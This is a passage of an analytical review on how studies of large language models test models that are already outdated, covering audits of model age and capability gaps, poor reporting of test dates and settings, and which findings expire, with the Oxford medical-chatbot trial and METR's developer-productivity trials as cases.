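In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) covered more papers in less detail. They collected 11,628 records dated from January 2023 to June 2026 from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. A program searched the titles and abstracts for the names of 53 model families, such as GPT-4 or Claude. About half of the records named a family with a known release date, and for these they calculated the lag, in quarters of a year, between the newest model's release and the paper's publication.

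The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about 18 months) in spring 2026. This rise is compatible with the plateau in Gabashvili's medians, because the mean rises if the oldest tenth of cases keeps ageing, even when the middle of the distribution, and so the median, stays the same.

Some of the rise would have happened whatever researchers did. When a model family gets no new releases, the lag of new papers that test it grows by one quarter every quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues therefore asked how much the lag would have grown if researchers had never changed which families they tested.

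Suppose that 80% of papers test family A, which gets no more releases, and 20% test family B, which its developer updates so often that the newest version is always one quarter old. At first A is also one quarter old, so the mean lag is one quarter. A year later A is five quarters old. If researchers still test the same mix of families, the mean lag is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 quarters, a rise of 3.2. If half of the researchers who tested A have switched to B, the mean lag is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6 quarters, a rise of 1.6, so switching has halved the rise.

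For the medical papers, Bin Tareaf and colleagues kept the mix of families as it was in 2023 and let each family age as it really did. The mean lag would then have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter and reached 10.92 quarters by spring 2026. It actually grew by 0.329 quarters per quarter. The share offset by moves to newer families is therefore

1 − 0.329/0.753 ≈ 56%,

with a 95% interval of 50% to 65%. Medical researchers do move to newer models, but at little more than half the speed they would need to stop the lag from growing.

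The first quarter of 2023 had only 52 records, and ChatGPT was then a few months old, so the lag could only increase. The 56% figure is more useful than the rise because it compares researchers' behaviour with the ageing of the models they started with.

### How the program dated the models

The lag depends heavily on the release date that the program gave to each name, and the errors go in both directions.

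The program recorded each paper as testing the newest version of a model family available when the paper appeared. If researchers tested the original GPT-4 in spring 2023 and published in summer 2025, their paper counts as a test of GPT-4.1, released the previous quarter. Its recorded lag is one quarter, although the model they tested was ten quarters old. Bin Tareaf and colleagues chose this rule to avoid exaggerating the lag. When they assumed that every paper used the earliest version of each family, the mean lag grew twice as fast, by 0.673 quarters per quarter.

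The name "ChatGPT" causes the opposite error. ChatGPT is a product that has run on many models, but the program treated the name as GPT-3.5, last released at the start of 2023. A paper from spring 2026 that tested GPT-5.2 but wrote only "ChatGPT" in its abstract gets a lag of 13 quarters instead of two. The published search pattern for GPT-4 also misses the common spelling "ChatGPT-4", which then counts as GPT-3.5. These errors could affect the results a lot, because the GPT-3.5 family accounts for 2,070 records, with a median lag of eight quarters. Gabashvili left out papers that described their model too vaguely to date it, which is safer but removes the worst-reported studies.

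The table of release dates also stops at the end of 2025, so a paper from spring 2026 has a measured lag of at least two quarters, even if it tested a model released that spring. The last two points of the trend therefore overstate the lag for papers on the newest models.

OpenAI released three dated versions of GPT-4o between May and November 2024, so a paper that says only "GPT-4o" leaves its model's age uncertain by up to 191 days. That uncertainty is smaller than for papers that say only "ChatGPT", but it is longer than the median time that Gabashvili's articles spent at a journal.

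### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to groups by chance, for example doctors who may use a chatbot and doctors who may not. This is the strongest common design for testing whether a tool helps, but it takes time. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that the median randomised trial tested a model released seven quarters before publication. After adjusting for the date, the models tested in trials were 4.6 quarters older than those in other studies with original data.

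They argue that the cause is the choice of model, not the length of the trials. They call a model family discontinued if it had no release after 2023, and 62% of the randomised trials named only discontinued families. Among studies that named a family still in development, the difference between trials and other studies was 0.02 quarters, or about two days. If they are right, researchers could reduce the delay by choosing newer models, which is much easier than shortening trials.

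The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Only 22 trials named a current family, so the 95% interval runs from half a quarter younger to half a quarter older. More importantly, the program could hardly have detected a difference in this group even if trials were much slower, because it gave every paper on GPT-4 the date of the newest GPT-4 version, regardless of when the tests took place. It would therefore give a two-year trial and a two-week study the same lag if they named the same family and appeared in the same quarter.

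The 62% figure has a similar problem. Bin Tareaf and colleagues say that a randomised trial takes one to two years, or four to eight quarters, from design to publication. A model that is seven quarters old at publication was therefore at most three quarters old when the trial began, and may not have been released yet. Many of the trials may have started with a current model that stopped getting updates before the results appeared. It is unfair to count these as a choice of old models, because the researchers couldn't have known that the updates would stop.

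Some of the models counted as discontinued may be newer ones that the abstract did not identify. The table shows how often each type of study named only discontinued model families, and how often its title or abstract gave a version, an access date or a similar detail.

| Type of study | Named only discontinued families | Gave a version or similar detail |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 64.8% | 36.9% |
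| Randomised trials | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| Comparative evaluations | 24.9% | 83.4% |
| Preprints | 15.6% | 77.3% |

The two types of study that gave the fewest details also seem to test the oldest models. This could be a coincidence, and reviews cover older work. But the same pattern would appear if many trial reports named the model only as "ChatGPT" and the program counted them as GPT-3.5. Reading the full text of the 36 trials in the discontinued group would show how many used GPT-3.5 and when they began.

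### Slow review, slow research or old models

The delay has at least three possible causes. Journals and conferences can be slow, the research can take a long time, or the authors can start with a model that is already old.

The journal that publishes a paper typically adds about four and a half months to the age of the tested models, and earlier rejections add an unknown amount. Faster review would help most with papers that test a new model and reach the journal quickly. It would do little for the quarter of articles with the oldest models, which were typically about two years old when the journal received the article.

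The effect of slow research is harder to assess. If careful work were the main reason for the models' age, studies in which people judge the answers should test older models than studies scored by computer. Gabashvili found a median age at journal receipt or preprint posting of 315 days for studies judged by people and 261 days for those scored by computer, but the difference was not statistically significant. Model age also had no clear relation to the complexity of the evaluation, with medians of 266 days for simple studies and 275 for complex ones. However, Gabashvili could tell whether people or a computer judged the answers in only 40% of the papers, and the adjusted estimate for human judging ranges from 21% lower model age to 69% higher, so a large effect is still possible.

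There is some evidence that authors choose old models. In the quarter of articles whose models were youngest at submission, the model was typically less than four months old, so this kind of study can be done without a long delay. A comparison of chatbots on exam questions also seems unlikely to take two years unless several journals rejected it. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the typical paper's models already fell short of the best available when they were tested. But researchers can have good reasons for using an older model, such as cost, a hospital's approval of one product, or a wish to compare results with earlier work.

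Separating these causes requires knowing when each team ran its tests. The time before submission could then be divided into the model's age at the test and the months spent on analysis, writing and earlier submissions. Gringras and Salahshoor found the test date in only 18.4% of the full papers they examined, and they say they do not know why researchers chose the models they did. Until more papers include test dates, one can say only that the wait at the final journal is usually the smaller part of the delay, and that the rest is some mixture of old models, slow work and earlier rejections.

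### The main AI conferences

Very little of this evidence comes from the conferences whose review cycles are usually compared with doubling times. Only 77 papers in Gabashvili's sample, or 4%, are conference papers. Their median model age was 509 days, almost the same as for journal articles. However, the 51 from 2026 have a median of 761 days, about twice that of the few from earlier years. This difference probably has more to do with which papers the searches found than with conferences. PubMed covers computer science poorly, and only 3% of the records Bin Tareaf and colleagues collected came from computer science venues.

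None of these audits measures model age at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. The closest evidence is from language research. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, extracted the models used in 74,029 papers from the ACL Anthology, an archive that includes ACL and the field's other main conferences. They checked which models the developers had since withdrawn or planned to withdraw, but did not calculate how old the models were at publication. A model's withdrawal status depends on the date of the check as well as on the paper.

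Data from Dong and colleagues show that conferences take up new kinds of model sooner than journals. At ACL and two similar conferences, the share of papers using an open-weight large language model, which anybody can download, rose from 23% in 2023 to 67% in 2024 and 82% in 2025. In *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, a journal in the same field, the share was 48% in 2024 and 74% in 2025. If the conferences' share rose steadily between those years, they reached the journal's levels five to six months earlier. Another journal, *Computational Linguistics*, was about a year or more behind the conferences. These estimates are rough, because each journal publishes fewer than a hundred papers a year and may attract different work. Dong and colleagues suggest that the journals may lag because they take longer to publish a paper after it is submitted.

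Measuring the models' ages directly would be difficult even with the full text of every conference paper. Dong and colleagues found that only 14% of mentions of closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, included the exact version. About 72% could at least be matched to a dated release by family name.

A rough estimate for NeurIPS can start from the preprints in Gabashvili's sample, where the median age of the newest model tested was 218 days. If a team posts its preprint on the day of the NeurIPS deadline with a newest model of that age, the model will be 359 days old when NeurIPS announces its decisions and 432 days old when the conference opens. The NeurIPS cycle then accounts for about half of the model's age at the conference, a much larger share than the final journal accounts for in the medical papers. If machine learning researchers test newer models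 than the researchers in that mostly medical sample, the total age is lower and the conference's share of it is higher.

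## How far the tested models fall short of the best available

A model's age is a poor guide to how much ability a study missed by testing it. In March 2024, a year after GPT-4's release, the best public model, Claude 3 Opus, scored only 0.3 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. In April 2026, a year after the release of OpenAI's o3, the gap between it and the leader, GPT-5.4 Pro, was 11.5 points.

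The best models now lose their lead much sooner than GPT-4 did. According to Epoch AI, the longest lead since GPT-4's was held by OpenAI's o1 and lasted a little over three months.

Developers also release strong and weak versions together. OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano on the same day, and they score 150, 146 and 141 in data from Epoch AI. A study that tested GPT-5 nano that day would have had a model age of zero, but its model would have scored nine points below the best available. A newer model can also be much weaker than an older one. GPT-5.5 Instant came out 12 days after GPT-5.5 and scores 15 points lower.

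In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor measured the capability gap, which is the difference in ECI points between the model a study tested and the best public model at the time.

### The typical gap

The audit began with 112,303 papers, dated January 2022 to April 2026, that matched keywords such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model" in OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work. Of these, 18,574 tested a named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. The audit concentrates on medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, but about 38% of the included papers cover other subjects. About a third of the 18,574 tested no model with an ECI score, which left 12,668 for the main calculation. If a paper tested several models, its gap is measured from the best of them.

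The median gap is 10.45 points, which is larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later. It is also larger than the average gap between the best open-weight and closed models, which Epoch AI puts at 8 points since January 2026.

The effect of this gap on a test score depends on the test. Epoch AI's fitted curves for each benchmark imply that 10.45 more points would raise a score of 50% to about 70% on WeirdML's unusual machine learning problems and to about 90% on ARC-AGI's visual puzzles, though neither benchmark resembles a medical or legal task.

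Gringras and Salahshoor also measured the gap on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The median gap is 94 Elo points. By the usual Elo formula, voters would prefer the best model's answer to the tested model's about 63% of the time.

About 17% of papers tested the best model available, while a quarter were at least 16.7 points behind it and a tenth were at least 23.4 points behind. Nearly half of the papers in that tenth are from 2025 and 2026 and tested GPT-3.5 or an older model.

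The gap between the tested models and the best available grew by about 4.07 points a year. The best available models improved by about 12.5 points a year over the same period, so researchers moved to better models at roughly two-thirds of the speed needed to keep up. The growth was very uneven, with a median gap of 12.63 points for papers from 2023, 2.21 for 2024 and 14.01 since then.

The 2023 median is a poor summary because 95% of that year's papers either tested the best model or trailed it by exactly 12.63 points, the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. A small change in the mix of papers could have moved the median from one of these values, 0 or 12.63, to the other. In 2024 GPT-4 was still close to the best model, so papers that kept using it trailed only slightly. Once reasoning models raised the top score, papers that still used GPT-4 trailed by much more.

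### Guessed test dates

The gap depends on when the model was tested. If a model scores C and the best public model on test day d scores F(d), the gap is F(d) − C. Most papers don't give the test date. For these, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later.

For the 746 papers with a stated test date and an ECI score, the median gap is 3.52 points, or a little over three months of progress at the frontier's pace during the audit period. The headline figure is equivalent to ten months.

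The table shows how the results change with the assumed delay. Papers with a stated date keep it in every row.

| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap (points) | Growth (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 days | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

An earlier test date gives a smaller gap because the best model was weaker then. The 180 days are the typical time between submission and publication, so the headline figure is calculated as if authors ran their tests on the day they submitted. That leaves no time for analysis, writing or an earlier rejection, so the gap for journal articles is probably too large. For preprints, the gap is probably too small, because they don't have to wait for a journal and 180 days is too long. The median gap is 12.63 points for journal articles and 2.91 for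 arXiv preprints, but the real difference may be smaller.

Assuming a full year between testing and publication probably makes the 3.83-point estimate too low. In 5,359 papers, the tested model had been out for less than a year at publication, so the calculation treats the model as tested on its release date, though few teams are that quick.

Papers that report a test date don't need an assumed one, but they may not be typical. Authors who report the date may also choose models more carefully. The reported dates come from papers whose full text was available, and these are more often from 2023 and 2024. The median gap for 2024 was small even with assumed dates, so the mix of years could explain part of the difference between 3.52 and 10.45.

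Setting the delay to zero compares the tested model with the best one available on publication day, which for most papers avoids having to guess when the tests were run. The gap between them is nearly 15 points, the more useful figure for somebody reading a new paper.

Without the missing test dates, it is unclear how that gap arose. If authors typically run their tests six months before publication, the models were mostly well behind when they were tested. If they run them a year before, most of the gap built up during analysis, writing and review. The first version of the audit attributed about a quarter of the headline gap to peer review, but Gringras and Salahshoor withdrew that estimate in the September version because comparing papers from different years can't isolate the effect of review.

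The same uncertainty affects conferences. At the current rate of 14 points a year, the frontier rises by about 8 points between the NeurIPS deadline and the opening day. The review cycle accounts for about 70% of a paper's gap at the conference if the paper is 3.5 points behind at the deadline, and 44% if it is 10.45 points behind.

### Papers that say only "ChatGPT"

The headline gap also depends on a guess about which model some researchers used. In 1,897 of the 12,668 papers, the main model is named only as "ChatGPT", which the audit treats as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. If those researchers used a newer model, the real gap is smaller.

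Gringras and Salahshoor recalculated the median gap in several ways. It falls to 7.49 points if they leave out every paper that mentions ChatGPT without a version, and to 2.21 if they assume that ChatGPT always meant the best model OpenAI offered at the time, even if only paying users could use it.

In 189 papers, the abstract said only "ChatGPT" but the full text named the model, so these papers help show which assumption is closer. The assumption that the model was GPT-3.5 Turbo made the gap too large for 119 of them and gave the right gap for the other 70. Assuming the newest model would also be wrong in many cases, because 46 of 75 tests run after GPT-4o's release in May 2024 used an older model.

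The typical paper trailed the frontier under every combination of date and scale that the audit reports, and under every treatment of ChatGPT. The exact figure of 10.45 is much less certain, and the typical gap on the day of testing may have been only a few points.

### Cheaper versions of the same model

Gringras and Salahshoor distinguish three ways a test can fall short of the frontier: the model is old, the researchers chose a weaker version when a stronger one was available, or they used settings that limited its performance. The capability gap combines the first two.

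For 4,014 papers, or about a third of those with a gap, a stronger model from the same family and of about the same age was already available. The stronger model's median advantage was 12.63 points. This median has to be positive because it covers only papers for which such a model existed.

The median is weaker evidence about researchers' general habits than it seems, because in 2,588 of the 4,014 papers the comparison is between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and the median is the difference between those two models. Many of these cases rely on the guess about which model "ChatGPT" refers to. Without the papers that mention ChatGPT but no version, the count falls to 1,981. On the Artificial Analysis index, the stronger sibling's median advantage is zero, and the audit does not explain why.

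Cost probably explains some of these choices, since a top reasoning model can cost 10 to 100 times as much per unit of text as a smaller model from the same developer. But the audit doesn't measure how often cost was the reason, and people sometimes plan to use the cheap model.

### Settings that papers leave out

The capability gap does not account for elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and other settings used in a test. For each benchmark, the ECI uses the best score a model achieved under any settings. A paper that tested GPT-5 with reasoning off therefore has the same gap as one that tested it with reasoning on, though the first test probably elicited much less of what GPT-5 can do.

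Readers often can't tell from a paper when or how a model was tested. Gringras and Salahshoor obtained the full text of 4,766 papers, of which 18.4% gave a test date. The share was 28% in medicine and 6% in coding. Of the 524 papers whose main model could reason, 21.2% reported whether reasoning was on. In abstracts the share was 2.2%. According to the first version of the audit, 72% of full texts described how the authors prompted the model, but fewer than 6% of those on models that could use tools reported whether the models used them.

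Papers may have used good settings without reporting them, and some of those that don't mention reasoning surely had it on. These percentages show how often readers lack the information. They don't measure how many points the models lost.

Several weak settings together can greatly reduce a model's performance. If nine separate choices each preserve 95% of performance and their effects are independent, 63% of it remains (0.95⁹). At 90% each, only 39% remains. For SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems, Gringras and Salahshoor combined estimates of nine such losses by multiplication, which reduced a score of 80.8% to an estimated 9.9%.

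That last number is an illustration, because six of the nine estimates are interpolated from other experiments, and some of the comparisons behind the other three also change the model. The effects are also unlikely to be independent, since longer reasoning can partly make up for missing tools.

### Coding the papers with an AI model

The audit's budget didn't allow for reading 112,303 papers by hand, so Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to select papers and extract the details. They had planned to use GPT-5.4 mini but switched partly because of cost, a pressure the researchers they were studying also faced. DeepSeek's model cost about 7% as much.

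They checked the results against papers they had both labelled by hand. Agreement is measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Their kappa with each other was 0.76 on whether a conclusion was about the tested model or about AI in general. DeepSeek's model scored 0.72 against their final labels, and Claude Opus 4.7, which they tried on the same sample, scored 0.77. A language model settled the disagreements between the two labellers under Gringras's direction, so the final labels weren't purely human.

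The two people agreed less on which model was a paper's main one. Their kappa was 0.68, below the 0.80 that their published plan required. They should have stopped to revise the method, but they continued because the check they ran used a different measure, which passed. They later replaced judgement with the rule of taking each paper's highest-scoring model. If anything, this rule slightly understates the gap. Taking the model furthest behind in each paper instead raises the median gap to 14.01 points.

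### Conclusions about "AI" in general

An estimated 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about AI or language models in general, although each study tested particular models. Gringras and Salahshoor call this kind of mismatch "capability misrepresentation" in the audit's full title, but say they don't mean that anybody acted in bad faith.

The figure includes a correction for DeepSeek's mistakes. Its model flagged only about 42% of abstracts. Compared with the hand-labelled papers, it caught about 75% of the general conclusions and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others. If q is the true share, then

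0.42 ≈ 0.75q + 0.05(1 − q),

which gives a q of about 53%. The audit's more detailed correction gives 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 48.2% to 56.9%. Using the labels of only one of the two people gives 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on which.

General conclusions are becoming more common. Their odds rise by about 23% a year, enough to raise a 50% share to 55% in a year. The share also rose among the hand-labelled papers, from 42% in 2022–2024 to 60% in 2025–2026, so the trend isn't just an effect of how DeepSeek's model labels abstracts. There are only 222 hand-labelled papers, though.

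A conclusion about language models in general is well supported if a study finds the same weakness in ten leading models from five companies, but not if it tested only one small model. The audit counts both cases the same way, so 52.5% is not the share of abstracts that generalize further than their evidence supports.

A stricter count by Gringras and Salahshoor comes closer to that. They counted papers that tested models at least 12 points behind the frontier, fell short on elicitation or its reporting, drew a general conclusion, and had no human performance to compare with. In medicine, law, education and scientific reasoning, 8.9% of papers met all four conditions. The share rises to 36.8% if papers must meet the first two conditions but only one of the last two.

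### Positive and negative findings

Gringras and Salahshoor found no evidence that papers with negative conclusions about AI had larger gaps between the tested models and the best available than papers with positive conclusions. They had predicted larger gaps in negative papers, and critics of such papers often suspect that the tested models were weak. After adjusting for field, year and journal, the gap in negative papers was 0.29 points smaller, with a 95% interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger. Even the upper end of that interval is less than a week of progress at the frontier.

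Papers with negative conclusions had slightly larger gaps in journals and in 2024, but smaller gaps among preprints and since 2025. The analysis was run in 14 versions with no correction for multiple comparisons, so a few such differences are unsurprising. DeepSeek's model was also somewhat unreliable at telling positive conclusions from negative ones, which could hide a small effect, though a large one is unlikely.

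This doesn't show that negative findings would hold for a better model. Optimistic and pessimistic researchers may test equally old models, but the pessimists' results could still change more often with a newer one, since improvement usually turns failures into successes. Gringras and Salahshoor describe their measure as "distance from the frontier, not distance from truth". They did not rerun any of the studies, so they can't say how many conclusions would change.

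## Which findings expire, which last and which cannot be repeated

Whether a new model overturns a study depends on what the study concludes. Iacono, who distinguished how current a claim is from how old the model is, also proposed a way to judge which conclusions new models are most likely to overturn.

### Four types of claim

The 40 studies in Iacono's audit appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each was a median of 281 days old, with the middle half between 75 and 478 days. For 35 of the studies, a successor to at least one tested model was already out. Only three clearly reran some or all of their tests on a successor, and one more added a newer model late without presenting it as an update. Readers of the other studies can't tell from the studies themselves whether the conclusions held for the next release. Because Iacono hand-picked the studies, these counts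 don't describe AI research in general.

From the audit, Iacono developed a scheme with four types of claim.

| Type of claim | Examples | How soon it is likely to expire |
|---|---|---|
| Current ability or ranking | Accuracy, leaderboard position, "AI can't do this" | Soon after a major release |
| Behaviour of a product | Refusals, speed, cost, use of tools | Soon after the product changes |
| Error patterns and mechanisms | Kinds of mistake, effects of prompt wording | Varies, because a pattern can outlast a score |
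| Effects on people and institutions | Trust, learning, ways of working | Often later, but the model still matters |

Even a small update can make claims about current ability out of date. When OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6, it reported gains ranging from 5.8 points on one agent benchmark to 15.1 points on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer.

Nobody has tested the scheme. Iacono did not check any of the 40 conclusions against newer models, and says researchers still need to find out whether different people would classify the same claims in the same way. The half-lives in the paper's title are only a metaphor, and Iacono estimates no rate of decay. The last column of the table therefore contains predictions. Two well-known trials, one of health advice and one of programming, give a rough idea of how accurate they are.

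### Health advice from chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the Oxford trial that Axios used as its main example of outdated research. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, with causes ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants then chose what to do, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

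Given the full text of a scenario, the models on their own named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users did, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of at most about 48%.

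Bean and colleagues traced the losses to two points in the conversation. First, users often left out symptoms the chatbot needed. In 16 of 30 transcripts the team read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. As a result, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations. Second, users failed to pick out the good suggestions. The chatbots offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the users' final lists were only slightly more accurate. Adam Mahdi, the senior author, told Science News in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that AI has the medical knowledge but people "struggle to get useful advice from it".

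Kevin Roose objected that the study's three models were old. They were when it was published on 9 February 2026, six months after the release of GPT-5. But the team collected its data between August and October 2024, when GPT-4o was only a few months old. The model became outdated during the nearly 16 months between the end of data collection and publication.

How much the objection matters depends on which result a reader cares about. If a newer model always named a relevant condition when given the full scenario, but the same proportion of its knowledge was still lost when people used it, their success rate would rise from 34.5% to about 36%. If the model instead asked such good questions that users left nothing out, but they still overlooked half of its correct suggestions, they would succeed about 48% of the time, roughly as often as the control group. A newer model has to both draw out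 the missing details and get users to notice its correct suggestions before people do clearly better with it than with a search engine.

Roose's objection applies more strongly to the result about what to do, because the models chose the wrong action 44% of the time. If a newer model chose correctly in 90% of cases and users lost the same proportion of correct answers, their success rate would rise from 44% to about 71%. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows whether that proportion would stay the same. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but said it was unclear whether real users would benefit.

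Researchers can't settle this by having another AI play the patient. When Bean and colleagues tried that, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

That weakens some of the later evidence supporting the study. *MedRoundsQA* (2026), a benchmark published in September, found that models diagnose less accurately when they gather information over a conversation than when they get it all at once. On 60 difficult cases, junior hospital doctors reached the right diagnosis 48% of the time, with fewer questions than the models, which were right 27% of the time. This fits the Oxford result, but the patients were simulated, and the models did worse partly because they stopped asking questions too early.

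Doctors had difficulty getting the right information from patients long before chatbots existed. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final one in 66 cases. Doctors learn to take a history because patients don't know which symptoms matter, and a new model doesn't change what patients know.

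A new model could change what the chatbot asks, but so could new instructions for an old model. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) tested chatbots that ask for more context in four user studies and reported benefits from asking. Some of the comparisons were with the same underlying model without the extra tuning and instructions. *SymptomAI* (2026) describes a much larger trial, which randomly assigned 13,917 people to one of five versions of a symptom-checking conversation in the Fitbit app. The hypothesis was that at least one version designed to ask follow-up questions would be more accurate than letting the user lead. If designs like these work, the Oxford finding could expire for a particular product without a new model.

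Some versions of the finding were too broad from the start. Bean and colleagues concluded that none of the models they tested was ready for direct patient care, which remains true of those models. But the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) said that large language models in general "present risks to people seeking medical advice". The headline of The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) was similarly general. Roose's objection applies most strongly to these general statements and least to the finding that people and chatbots failed to pass information to each other.

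### Developers with and without AI

The models in METR's trial of software developers were much newer at publication, but the trial's main result came into doubt sooner. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) came out in July 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the two main models used, was about five months old.

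Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted a saving of nearly 40%.

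To explain the slowdown, Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings and examined 21 possible causes. They found evidence that five contributed. Some possible causes were limits of the AI, which a better model might remove. Others concerned the developers, who were unusually fast without AI because they knew their projects so well. Becker and colleagues warn that future models might speed up developers even in the same setting.

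An earlier trial shows that the setting matters as well as the model. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 96 Google engineers did the same complex task, and estimates that those with AI were about 21% faster, though with a wide confidence interval. The engineers' AI tools dated from the summer of 2024, before Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If newer models were all that mattered, METR's developers should have gained more than Google's. The two trials had different people, tasks and tools, and at least one of these differences must have outweighed the progress in models.

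METR began a second trial in August 2025. METR (2026) published the results in February, with separate estimates for developers returning from the first trial and for new recruits. A negative number in the table means that tasks took less time with AI.

| Trial and group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
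| From August 2025, new recruits | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI saved time. The evidence that the effect has changed since the first trial is stronger. If these are 95% intervals and the estimates are independent, the estimate for returning developers differs from the original by about 2.3 standard errors, and a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in 40. The estimates aren't independent, because the same ten people took part in both trials, but chance alone is still an unlikely explanation.

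It is much harder to say what caused the change, because the tools weren't the only difference. Developers had started to use agents such as Claude Code and Codex, but METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50 and recruited from a wider range of projects. More developers now refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

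A trial can underestimate how much time AI saves if developers hold back tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take an hour without AI, and that AI halves the time for 50 of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would save 25% of the time across all 100 tasks. If the developer keeps 30 of the 50 tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the other 70 take 60 hours with AI, and the trial measures a saving of only 14%.

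A reanalysis of METR's data supports this account. In the blog post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a 6% speed-up overall and a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. AI therefore probably saved the most time on the tasks that developers were most likely to withhold.

Other problems affect the time records. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task took. Some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. The quality of the work also sometimes differed. METR thinks the real speed-up is probably larger than its estimates, but calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the speed-up. The summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the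 new data suggest recent models speed developers up materially.

Other evidence, based on the amount of code merged, points to larger gains. In a July note, Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of the company's researchers, though others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as before. Becker and colleagues designed their trial to avoid that assumption, because AI can lead people to write longer code that does the same thing.

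METR's result fits Iacono's scheme poorly. It concerns how people work, the type of claim that should often last longest, but it became doubtful within months. The Oxford result also concerns people, and its explanation still looks sound after two years. The difference seems to be how much each result depends on the AI's ability. A patient may leave out a symptom however good the chatbot is, whereas an agent that can do a whole programming task changes how a developer works. Iacono allows for this by recommending that authors ask whether their explanation depends on ability or product design, and asking that seems more useful than classifying the claim by type.

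The 2025 trial's finding that developers misjudged how AI affected their speed may last longer than its finding that AI slowed them down. Even after finishing the work, their estimates were off by about 39 percentage points. METR still cites this error as a reason to distrust developers who report very large gains, although it hasn't shown that people misjudge newer tools by as much.

### Theorems, methods and known failures

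A theorem stays true when companies release new models, but it can lose practical value if people stop using the algorithm it describes.

Methods often outlast the numbers they first produced. METR has had to write harder tasks as models improved, but it still compares models by their 50% time horizons.

A method can also expire if it relies on a model or on people's habits. METR's trial design needed developers willing to do half their tasks without AI, and it became unreliable as fewer developers were willing. Researchers also train AI models to grade the answers of other models. Trišović cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who found that these graders do poorly on answers from newer models. A paper that introduces such a grader may therefore need updating even if its method is sound.

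Some findings about what AI models can't do last, and others expire. GPT-4o scored low on SWE-bench Verified, but the conclusion that leading models can't solve most of its problems stopped being true when GPT-5 solved about three-quarters of them.

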